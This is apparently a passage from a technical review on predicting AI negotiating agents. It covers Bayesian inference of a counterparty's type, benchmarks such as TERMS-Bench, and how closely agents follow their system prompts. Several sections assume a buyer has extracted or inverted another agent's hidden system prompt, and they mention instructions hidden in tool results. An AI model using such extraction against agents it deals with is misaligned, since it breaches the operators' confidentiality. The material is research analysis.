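An agent can also bluff. If the monitor agent has an $80 floor but knows that the buyer is drawing conclusions from its refusals, it can refuse $90 and $92 as reliably as an agent with a $95 floor would. A buyer who still expects an ordinary bargainer will wrongly assign a probability of 0.89 to the $95 floor. One who expects the bluff will use 0.98 instead of 0.4 and 0.3 for the chances that an agent with an $80 floor refuses each offer, and the posterior will stay at 0.5. By bluffing, the seller risks losing the sale, since the buyer may give up and leave.

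### Players who predict each other

Bayesian learning can succeed even when both sides are learning and each one's moves depend on its forecast of the other. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeatedly play the same game, know their own payoffs and choose their best response to what they believe about the others. If their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually used, Bayesian updating eventually leads them to predict future play accurately. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

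A player's beliefs meet this condition if they contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give a positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy. This can be difficult because the opponent's strategy is itself a response to what the opponent has learned. The economist John Nachbar argued that in some games it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that includes such responses.

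Foster and Young (2001) show how prediction can break down in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. In the paper's version, neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose B has been alternating, and A expects tails next and so plays tails. If B is good at predicting A, B will expect tails and play heads, making A's forecast wrong.

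Both players could be right about the probabilities only if at least one of them intended to choose at random. A rational player chooses at random only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. If tastes can take any value in a range, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so in every round at least one player predicts badly. Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who plan ahead, whatever learning method they use. An outside observer may do better, because the players' average behavior can be quite regular even when neither can predict the other's next move.

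Haggling over a monitor is less adversarial than matching pennies because both sides gain from a deal. AI agents also don't fit the assumption of perfect rationality, since a language model picks its output partly at random. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) models them as players who draw one possible opponent strategy from their posterior and respond to it. Kang proves that such agents eventually play close to equilibrium in infinitely repeated games. The proof relies on the grain-of-truth assumption and excludes a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors.

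These theorems about success apply to the long run, so they guarantee a buyer nothing after five rounds. They also guarantee accurate predictions only for the play that occurs. A buyer who never offers more than $70 for the monitor will soon predict every refusal correctly but will never learn whether the floor is $80 or $95.

### Different goals behind the same moves

The monitor agent may have refused $92 because its floor is $95, because it has orders to wait for a regular customer, or because its operator is testing demand and doesn't intend to sell. If each of these makes a refusal nearly certain, the likelihood ratios between them are close to 1, and further refusals will not distinguish them. *EpiAgent* (2026), a system for training language-model agents, has the same limit. It trains an agent to guess its opponent's private information and rewards each guess for how well it predicts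 what happens next. The agent never has to see the true answer, but this training cannot favor the right guess over a wrong one that predicts the same moves.

Observing the agent in other situations can often show which explanation is right. An agent with a $95 floor would probably accept an offer of $96, while one waiting for a regular customer would probably refuse it. Some ambiguity is also harmless, since doubling all of an agent's payoffs would not change its behavior.

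Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no amount of observation removes. They were writing about machines that learn what humans want by watching them. They divide a person into a reward function, R, which is what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The behavior, or policy, is

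π = p(R).

An observer sees only an agent's policy, π, which is how it acts in each situation, and not its reward function or the planner that turns that reward function into a policy. Any reward function is compatible with π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. An observer who knows nothing about the planner therefore can't rule out any reward function from behavior alone. A machine that acts on the wrong one could do at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

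Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do, is not enough to identify an agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Under one absurd explanation, the monitor seller wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Under another, it wants only to do exactly what it does, and does it perfectly. A few lines of code can build either explanation from any other account of the same behavior, so both are close to the simplest possible. A few lines can also reverse the sign of both the planner and the reward, so a seller that wants a high price and bargains sensibly is hardly simpler than one that wants a low price and always picks the worst way to get it.

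Their argument that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. They point out that human biases take a lot of information to describe and that people disagree about what is rational. But an explanation can be long and still be the shortest one that produces the behavior. A similar argument would count against physics, since you can always replace simple laws with a "law" that lists every event in order. Neither objection affects the explanation that reverses the seller's signs, which remains about as simple as the sensible one.

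A buyer may not care which explanation is true, because all of them give the same policy and so predict the same moves. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, similarly distinguishes predicting people's behavior from working out their preferences in order to satisfy them. However, the proofs assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation. A buyer who has seen two refusals has to guess what the agent would do at $94 or on the last day of a sale, and that guess depends on what the buyer thinks the agent is trying to achieve.

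Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People do it all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable want or an ordinary mistake. An observer who adds such assumptions can learn the rest from behavior. In probabilistic terms, the likelihood of a policy given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners,

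and it has no value until the observer supplies P(p), the probability of each planner.

A counterparty may be able to measure much about an AI agent that it would have to assume about a human. A buyer with a copy of the agent's base model can write a price floor of $80 into a prompt, offer $90 many times and count the refusals. The buyer couldn't run this test on a person, because nobody can replace a person's own wants with an assigned floor and record hundreds of sales. In the monitor example, a refusal rate near 0.4 would give a posterior of 0.89, and a rate near 0.8 would give 0.63. The count will mislead the buyer if the real prompt contains something else that affects refusals, such as an order never to accept an early offer.

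## How well language-model agents infer and use a counterparty's type

A buyer who knows how each type of seller would respond to an offer can use Bayes' rule to calculate from refusals how likely each type is. Language-model agents rarely do this calculation explicitly. They read the offers and messages and write the next move, making any inference about the seller's type in the process. Researchers can measure how good that inference is only if they know the seller's hidden type.

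Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built TERMS-Bench for this purpose. (Erica and Fangzhao Zhang are not the Zhangs of the extraction and inversion experiments.) The agent under test buys or sells one item over up to ten rounds. Its counterparty is a program with a hidden reservation value, urgency and stance. When the program is selling and makes a counteroffer, its new price is

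new price = old price − λ × (old price − r) + noise,

where r is its reservation value and λ is the fraction of the remaining distance it gives up. The value of λ starts at 0.12 and rises with urgency, by up to 0.28. It is 0.10 higher for a conciliatory seller and 0.10 lower for an aggressive one, and it falls if the buyer has been conceding quickly.

Suppose the laptop seller followed this rule. With a $400 floor, medium urgency (0.5) and a neutral stance, λ would be 0.26, and the seller would cut its price from $480 to about $459. A seller with higher urgency (0.9) and a $424 floor would make the same cut. The next cut would be about $15 for the first seller and $13 for the second, a difference that the noise could easily hide. A buyer therefore has to estimate the floor, urgency and stance together.

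In most versions of the program, holding firm makes a conciliatory counterparty more likely to accept an offer and an aggressive one less likely. An agent that could tell them apart would therefore have good reason to bargain differently with each.

### Accurate beliefs and good deals

Zhang and colleagues ran 13 agents through the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no price that both sides could accept. In every round, each agent reported its estimate of the program's type.

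Every agent except GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model included for comparison, closed at least 95% of the possible deals. The agents differed much more in how much of the surplus they captured, where the surplus is the distance between the two sides' reservation values and failed deals count as zero. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69%. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro captured only 52%, although it closed 99.9% of the possible deals. GPT-4o-mini captured 19%, less than the 39% captured by a fixed rule that moves 30% of the way toward its own limit with each offer.

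Agents with more accurate beliefs about their counterparty did not reliably capture more surplus. Belief error, an average of the errors on reservation value, urgency and stance, ranged only from 0.212 to 0.271. Grok 4.20 had the lowest error but ranked ninth in surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest error and ranked fifth. GPT-4o-mini captured less than a third as much surplus as Gemini, despite having more accurate beliefs.

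For every frontier model, the average error in the agents' beliefs also stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds of negotiation, mostly because of mistakes about stance. More evidence can mislead a Bayesian agent in a particular case, but it cannot raise the agent's expected error. Part of the rise may occur because easy negotiations tend to end early and drop out of the later averages, but the agents should still have learned something from ten rounds of offers.

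### Separating inference from action

An agent may do badly because it misjudges the counterparty or because it acts badly on a correct judgment. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues replayed the negotiations under three conditions. In the first, the agent drew its own conclusions from the prices and messages. In the second, it received the exact posterior each round, calculated from the program's true formulas. In the third, it was told the program's actual type.

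They also calculated a reference strategy by working backward from the last round to find the best move in each situation. The gap between the reference strategy's average profit and the agent's own then splits into three parts:

- inference = profit with the posterior − profit with own inference
- uncertainty = profit with the type revealed − profit with the posterior
- control = profit of the reference strategy − profit with the type revealed

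The table shows each part as a percentage of the gap for the four agents the paper discusses. The parts add up to 100%, so the last share for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 and the middle share for GPT-4o-mini come from subtracting the other shares from 100%.

| Agent | Surplus captured | Belief error | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 0.222 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
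| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% | 0.229 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60% | 0.212 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 0.251 | −6% | 8% | 98% |

A share can exceed 100% because another can be negative. Suppose Opus 4.7 made an average of $30 by itself and the reference strategy made $50, a gap of $20. Given the posterior, Opus 4.7 would make $30.20, which closes 1% of the gap. With the type revealed, it would make $56.20. The additional $26 is 130% of the gap. Opus 4.7 would then make $6.20 more than the reference strategy, so control's share would be −31%.

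An agent can beat this reference because the reference works with rounded values, such as reservation values in steps of 50 and only five levels of urgency. The reference also has to infer the type from the program's behavior, whereas the agent in the third condition is told the type.

GPT-4o-mini recovered almost none of its losses even when it knew the program's exact limit, and giving it the posterior made its results slightly worse. It reached a deal in only 52% of the negotiations where one was possible, a problem that better information about the counterparty does not fix.

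More surprisingly, Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the posterior. The reference strategy has little information beyond the posterior except direct access to the tone and posture behind each message, so the posterior should have been enough to close most of the gap. Much of the loss labeled "uncertainty" seems to come from an inability to act on probabilities rather than from missing information.

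In the laptop sale, probabilities are harder to use than a known price floor. A buyer who knows that the floor is $400 can offer a little more than that and wait. If the buyer instead thinks the floor is $400 with probability 0.6 and $430 with probability 0.4, they have to weigh the chance of a refusal against the cost of a higher offer, and do so again after every reply. An agent like Opus 4.7 may therefore benefit much more from a leaked price floor than from a careful estimate of it.

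### When informative messages hurt

Four of the program's six versions form two matched pairs. The versions in each pair follow the same rules for prices and acceptances, but one version's messages reflect its stance and the other's are always neutral and noncommittal. GPT-5.2 writes the messages after the program has chosen its move, so the wording can't affect the price.

All 13 agents captured less surplus with informative messages than with neutral ones. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically significant for nine agents. Informative messages could not make a perfect bargainer do worse, because it could always ignore them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages led the agents to concede too much and that pressure made their play brittle. The informative messages also differed from the neutral ones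 in emotional tone, so the agents may have understood the clues and still responded to the tone.

The penalty from the messages shrank for all eleven models tested when the team replaced the artificial prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products, which gave the models real products and familiar prices to go by. The models' ranking stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.90).

The program differs from a deployed agent in ways that could make inference easier or harder. It follows one formula throughout, and arguments cannot lower its price. A prompted model may act less consistently, but it may also accidentally reveal its limit in conversation, which the program never does. The agents also did not have the formula, so they had to guess both how the program behaved and what its type was.

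### Beliefs inside the model and beliefs it states

The belief errors in TERMS-Bench come from what agents report, and a model may represent more than it reports. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked inside three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, as they played three kinds of game:

- **Repeated matrix games.** Two players each choose A or B in every round and receive points from a known table. The opponent chooses at random with fixed probabilities, which the model has to infer from past rounds.
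- **A larger version of Kuhn poker.** Three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- **The Chameleon.** All players but one know a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know the word.

The team recorded the numbers in each model's hidden state just before it chose a move. They trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict the hidden fact from those numbers. In a separate test, they asked the model directly about that fact, such as which card an opponent was most likely to hold.

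The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers on four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the team could not train an ordinary probe and used a cruder measure. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, since they were trained on many games with known answers and the models answered without such training. But the models must have done part of the calculation themselves, because a linear formula trained directly on the payoffs and past moves did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium.

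Accuracy fell when an inference took several steps. When the prompt described two possible opponents by how often each played A, the probes on the larger models identified the right one more than 75% of the time. When each opponent had different habits in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy dropped below 65%. Accuracy was also low when the prompt gave only the opponents' payoffs and the model had to infer how each would play.

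### Drift from Bayesian updating

Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether beliefs changed by the right amount after each move. For two hypotheses z and z′, they compared the change in the model's log odds,

log [b(z) / b(z′)] after the move − log [b(z) / b(z′)] before it,

with the change that Bayes' rule requires,

log [P(move | z) / P(move | z′)].

Here b is the model's belief, either decoded by the probe or stated in words. Across many games, the correlation between these two changes shows whether beliefs move in the right direction, and the slope of the fitted line shows whether they move far enough.

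In the monitor sale, an ordinary seller's refusal of $90 should raise the buyer's log odds that the floor is $95 by log(0.98/0.4), or about 0.90. A buyer who started at a probability of 0.5 would then move to 0.71. With a slope of 0.5, the log odds would rise only half as much, and the buyer would reach 0.61.

Early in the matrix games, Llama's internal beliefs moved by about the right amount, but later they moved too little. The correlation for internal beliefs fell to less than half its starting value by the tenth round of the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. The models' stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely from the start and also got worse. The prompts were short and contained the full history, so the models had not lost access to the evidence.

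The opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover from Llama's hidden state, and the middle ones were the hardest. Sobotka and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an opponent could exploit this by behaving well at first, taking advantage in the middle, and behaving well again near the end.

### From belief to action

A player who thinks the opponent will choose A with probability b(A) should pick the action with the highest expected payoff,

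b(A) × (payoff if the opponent plays A) + b(B) × (payoff if the opponent plays B).

Sobotka and colleagues applied this rule to the beliefs they had decoded from Llama in 1,000 matrix games. The rule would have earned more than Llama's own play in about 95% of the games. Llama's own play covered 34% of the distance between random and perfect play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have covered 96% of the remaining distance.

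The 95% figure includes even tiny gains. The team compared the rule with the probabilities the model gave to both actions, so a model that chose correctly with probability 0.99 would still show a small loss. Many of the mistakes also had nothing to do with the model's beliefs about its opponent. In the paper's sample game, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. When payoffs are drawn at random, about half of these games have one action that is always better. A model that picks the worse action in such a game has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it believes.

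One cause of these mistakes was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the better action, but it was much less reliable when B was better. The preference for A persisted even when the team listed B first. The open models also had to reply with only a letter, so they couldn't work out the answer in writing.

Changing the models' beliefs by altering their hidden states had a limited effect on their play. When the team shifted a model's belief toward a different opponent, its choices in the matrix games moved toward the ones it would make against that opponent in about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more but did not consistently raise their scores. Giving Opus 4.7 the exact posterior did not consistently raise its score either.

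A model can also act well without a detectable belief about its opponent's type. The probes performed worst in the test where the prompt gave only the opponents' payoffs, but Llama still chose the best action 94% of the time. It may have chosen directly from the opponent's past moves without first working out the opponent's type.

### Closed models and written reasoning

Outsiders can't read the hidden states of closed models, so Sobotka and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on what they said and did. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, stated more accurate beliefs in almost every test. They also did better with the "red" and "blue" rounds than with the simpler version, presumably because they could work through the extra information and use it. Their updates still drifted away from Bayes' rule, but more slowly.

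The team compared payoffs only for GPT-5.4 mini, which did not reason in writing. In games with two actions, the best response to the model's own stated beliefs would have earned more than the action it chose in 8.5% of trials. With a third action, this rose to 28.1%. These figures are not strictly comparable with the 95%, which used decoded beliefs, but the open models showed a gap with stated beliefs too. GPT-5.4 mini seems to have largely solved the simplest games without learning a method that works in slightly larger ones.

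Newer models than these are now in use, and the evidence on how they would do is mixed. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-5.5 captured more surplus than GPT-5.4 (61% against 53%), but Claude Opus 4.7 captured slightly less than Opus 4.6. The agents in that benchmark gained little from the posterior even at the highest reasoning setting available, so written reasoning alone does not close the gap in a ten-round negotiation.

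### Training agents to infer and act

Operators can also train an agent on this task. *EpiAgent* rewards a model when its guesses about its opponent predict what happens next, and alternates this training with training on how to act. Its opponents are closer to deployed agents than the program in TERMS-Bench, because they are language models with a hidden persona, such as a particular negotiating style. There are only three personas for bargaining and four for a version of Kuhn poker. All the agents run on the same small base model, Qwen2.5-3B, so the trained agent is familiar with its opponent's underlying model but doesn't know how it is configured.

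The agent's guesses about the persona became more accurate during training. To test whether training the guesses helped, the team also trained a version that made guesses but was trained only on its actions. The full version averaged a higher reward in bargaining (0.321 versus 0.204) and in poker (0.091 versus 0.031), although it did worse against one of the five poker opponents.

The team then replaced the finished agent's guesses with either a random persona or the true one. The table gives the agent's average reward against an untrained opponent that reasons in writing before each move.

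| Game and role | Random persona | Agent's own guess | True persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first role | 0.009 | 0.160 | 0.197 |
| Bargaining, second role | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.506 |
| Poker, first role | 0.049 | 0.181 | 0.232 |
| Poker, second role | 0.091 | 0.172 | 0.195 |

The agent's own guesses gave it 70% to 80% of the benefit of knowing the true persona in three of the four cases, but only 23% in the second bargaining role. Unlike GPT-4o-mini with the posterior, this agent could use better information whenever it had some.

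The agent acts on a single guess at each step, not on a full set of probabilities, so the training does not teach Bayesian updating as such. The tests also don't measure whether the agent's confidence changes by the right amount. The accuracy test covered only the bargaining agents' personas, not their secret price limits. A persona from a list of three or four is much easier to identify than a price limit that could be any number.

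## How far knowing the instructions makes an agent predictable

Even a correct guess at an agent's persona or price limit leaves some doubt about its next move. A buyer who knows only the base model m and the history h has to average over every configuration c the agent might have. A buyer who also knows c doesn't need to average, but can still only assign each move a a probability, P(a | m, c, h), unless the agent always makes the same move in the same situation.

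### The gain in bits

Suppose operators tell half of all agents to cooperate in some game and the other half to defect, and the agents comply 90% of the time. Information theory measures the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event in bits. If the event has probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Without the instructions, the buyer expects cooperation with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. With them, the probability is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the uncertainty is 0.47 bits in both cases. The instructions therefore remove 0.53 bits, and the remaining 0.47 comes from the agents' own inconsistency.

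An inferred instruction may be wrong. If such inferences are right 80% of the time, and an agent that seems to have been told to cooperate does so with probability 0.9 when the inference is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, the overall probability that it cooperates is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

| What the buyer has | Forecast of cooperation | Best guess is right | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
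| Base model only | 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| Recovered instruction, right 80% of the time | 0.74 or 0.26 | 74% | 0.83 bits |
| True instruction | 0.9 or 0.1 | 90% | 0.47 bits |

The gain falls from 0.53 bits to 0.17, so an error in one recovery out of five removes about two thirds of it.

The buyer keeps even that much only by allowing for errors in the recovered instructions. A buyer who trusts them all will forecast 0.9 when the true frequency is 0.74. A standard way to score forecasts is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. When forecasts match the true frequencies, this average equals the uncertainty in the table. The trusting buyer scores 0.74 × 0.15 + 0.26 × 3.32 = 0.98, barely better than a buyer who never saw the instructions.

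### Chance in the software and the hardware

Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from random token sampling. As Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), one different token can lead to a different tool call, whose result affects everything the agent does afterward.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much agents vary when they repeat a task. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding an email or booking a meeting, ten times per task at a temperature of 1.0. The simulated tools always gave the same result for the same call, so every difference came from the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for the values passed to the tools. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Some of the differences in values were trivial, such as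 "Alice" and "alice", but the pattern suggests that a buyer could more easily predict whether the laptop seller will check its stock than the exact price it will quote.

The agents were less consistent on vague tasks. The values agreed at 0.72 on clearly specified tasks and 0.52 on ambiguous ones, so having every word of a system prompt would probably help a buyer less if the prompt were vague. In Mehta's *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents that answered questions by searching averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten identical runs.

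A temperature of zero does not remove the variation completely. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,010. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the order can change when a server processes a request alongside other people's. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the resulting difference can change which one is selected. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces similar differences to caching, in which a server reuses earlier calculations, even when the server handles each request alone.

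This numerical noise matters mainly when the agent's choice is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the effect is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that is almost certain to refuse $300 for the laptop will refuse it on any server, but if it is undecided about $405, it might accept on one server and refuse on another. Even a buyer who knew its whole prompt could not predict its answer to the $405 offer.

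### How reliably agents follow their prompts

The example assumed that agents follow their instructions 90% of the time. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found much lower rates when a user contradicted the system prompt. It used simple rules that a program could check. For instance, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. The six models followed a single rule in 74.8% to 90.8% of replies. When two rules conflicted, they followed the one in the system prompt only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time. GPT-4o, at 40.8%, did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

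Developers have since trained models to give the system prompt priority. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports that such training at OpenAI raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), by McCauley, Kan and Martin of the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations, which upheld the system prompt against a conflicting user 84.6% of the time on average. They did worst on rules about which tools they could call. Overall scores, which also cover conflicting instructions hidden in tool results, ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Because scores vary this much, a buyer needs to know the base model to judge how well a recovered rule predicts the agent's behavior.

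The order of the instructions also matters. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. An operator's rule at the start lost most of its conflicts with later instructions on every Qwen model, but on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models it won most of the conflicts in which the model acted on either instruction. When two rules within the system message contradicted each other, the earlier one usually won, and the later one won in only 11% to 36% of cases. A buyer reading a long recovered prompt might not spot such a contradiction, and the agent's replies would seldom reveal it, since at most 2.9% of the replies to conflicting pairs mentioned the conflict or hedged about it.

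Haggling rarely involves direct contradictions of this kind, since an offer of $390 is below the seller's minimum but doesn't tell the agent to ignore it. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary conversation. They gave seven models one lasting rule, continued the conversation on related subjects, and checked between turns 3 and 12 whether each model still met both the rule and the latest request. Success rates ranged from 62.4% to 100%. The average was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, so 90% is a fair assumption for a single simple rule.

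However, in 88.6% of the failures they examined, the model could still state the rule it was breaking. An agent may therefore recite a real instruction that it is not following. These rules came from the user, and an agent might treat rules in a system prompt differently.

Real prompts also contain many rules. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy in long conversations fell by more than 40% when models had to follow several constraints at once. If an agent follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all ten only about 60% of the time.

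### Similar prompts that produce different behavior

Extraction and inversion often produce a paraphrase of the hidden instructions. A buyer who tests a copy of the base model under that paraphrase assumes it has the same effect as the original, but small differences in wording can make that assumption badly wrong.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. (Jinyi Ye is not the Ye of the inversion method Inv²A.) Both agents had the same strategic persona, written in plain, descriptive or tabular form. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain version and 23.0% with the descriptive one. The largest gap between any two formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A descriptive text may suggest things that a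 plain one does not, which could explain part of the gap, but a buyer's paraphrase may also add or lose such suggestions.

Wording doesn't always matter this much. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) tested 625 combinations of prompts on two Llama 3.1 models in a word game and found no significant effect on how long the games lasted. This result is only mildly reassuring, because the models played badly under every prompt.

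These results explain why a high similarity score between two prompts is weak evidence that they produce similar behavior. A judge like the language model in output2prompt's tests compares what the prompts mean. The buyer needs to know how far apart two probabilities are,

|P(a | m, c, h) − P(a | m, c′, h)|,

where c′ is the configuration with the recovered prompt in place of the real one. This depends on how the agent's own model responds to the words, which may not be what anyone reading them would expect. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a set of positions from the board game Ludo, an instruction to play safely made a Claude Haiku model more aggressive. Offered a choice between capturing a piece and a safe move, it captured 88% of the time, up from 66% with no such instruction.

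A buyer who has the original prompt and a copy of the model can measure the difference by running the prompt and the paraphrase many times each and counting the moves. Without the original prompt, the best substitute is to try several versions of the paraphrase. If they all lead to the same behavior, the exact wording probably doesn't matter much.

The test also has to resemble the real situation. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) had agents play three text games with the same choices and resources but different stories, about a disease, a computer fault and a murder. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behavior as the assigned persona did, although the persona made a substantial difference within any one story. Two prompts might produce the same answers to customers' questions but different prices.

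### Memory, tools and the other side

A recovered system prompt is also rarely the whole configuration. If s is the system prompt and r is everything else, such as memory, retrieved documents and tool results, then a buyer who knows s exactly still has to average over r:

P(a | m, s, h) = Σ P(a | m, s, r, h) × P(r | m, s, h), taken over every possible r.

Hydari and Iqbal point out that two requests that look identical to a user are different inputs to the model if the agent's memory or the files it fetched have changed. How much this matters depends on where the operator keeps the important facts. If a pricing tool supplies the laptop seller's minimum price each morning, a buyer who has the full prompt still doesn't know that price.

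An agent's behavior also depends on who it interacts with. Ye and colleagues repeated their test against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates. Changing the persona from plain to descriptive changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 percentage points on average against these programs, compared with 75 when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. When both players react to each other's last moves, an early difference can grow. For DeepSeek-V3.2, however, changing the persona had a smaller effect between two agents than against the programs.

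In *Project Deal*, Anthropic found that items sold for an average of $24.18 when a Claude Opus 4.5 agent sold to a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent and $18.63 when it sold to another Opus agent. Differences between the items may explain some of this gap. Still, measuring how an agent treats one kind of customer may not show how it will treat others.

### Whether the prompt or the base model matters more

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) held one side's instructions fixed and changed the model. One agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, though it could give some away if that seemed reasonable. Another agent asked for the money. Fifteen agents played both roles against one another in 1,049 games. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variance in the amount given away, and which agent asked for it explained 2%. Without the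 most extreme agents, the shares were 22% and 4%. Although the holders all had the same instructions, the share of games in which they refused the opening request ranged from 27% to 100%, depending on the agent.

A buyer who had recovered that instruction word for word would therefore have learned little without knowing which model was following it. Knowing the model's public name might not have been enough either. When the team trained Qwen3-8B further on conversations in which the assistant persuades people, the share it gave away as a holder rose from 12% to 84%.

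The particular pairing of agents accounted for another 3% of the variance. The remaining 48% or so was variation between repeated games by the same pair, which knowing both agents and both prompts did not explain. The holder's first concession strongly predicted the result. Holders that first gave $5 or less went on to give everything in 4% of games, compared with 95% for those that first gave more than $50. Even a buyer with the full prompt should therefore keep revising predictions based on the agent's moves.

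*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) varied both the model and part of the prompt in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. Each model first bargained with itself under a common prompt. On average, the buyer got 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. This order was the same when the agents could exchange only numbers and when delay cost nothing. But the patience the prompt assigned to each side, meaning how much it valued a later payment, explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment produced. Both agents knew both sides' patience, so part of the effect of an agent's patience may have come from how the other side responded to it.

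These shares of variance depend on the range of cases in each experiment as well as on the agents. In the tests by Sadab and colleagues, every holder had the same instruction, so the instruction could not explain any of the variance. Liang and Xu gave agents different levels of patience, and a narrower range would have reduced the share that patience explained. A buyer should therefore ask what varies most among the agents it is likely to meet. The prompt will matter more if many shops rent the same model and set very different limits, while the model will matter more if they all run the same template on different models.

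Two other experiments found that the instructions had large effects. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, a 2025 study of trust games, found that a selfish or unselfish persona mattered much more than the choice among ChatGPT-4, Bard and Claude. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents. The results depended on who had written the instructions and varied at least as much as in negotiations between humans. According to Liang and Xu, all the agents in that experiment ran on the same model.

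The type of instruction also seems to matter, with numbers often affecting behavior much more than words about style. Levels of patience are numbers, and so are the asking prices that explained most of the difference between aggressive and other sellers in *Project Deal*. Most of the personas in *LUDOBENCH* had weak effects, and the greedy one, which gave the agent a concrete goal, had the strongest. Exceptions include the risk personas in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which strongly affected play in a simulated race to develop AI. But if numbers usually matter most in bargaining, prompt inversion is poorly suited to the task because it recovers exact figures poorly.

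Knowing which model an agent uses still helps predict its behavior when the prompt is secret, because models have fairly stable tendencies. The 25 models Affonso tested cooperated at very different rates, and the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested in TERMS-Bench differed widely in the surplus they captured. However, these tendencies vary with the model version and the conditions. The Qwen models' cooperation rates averaged 70% but ranged from 53% to 91%, and the buyer's share with GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when the agents could send only numbers.

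### Using one model to predict another

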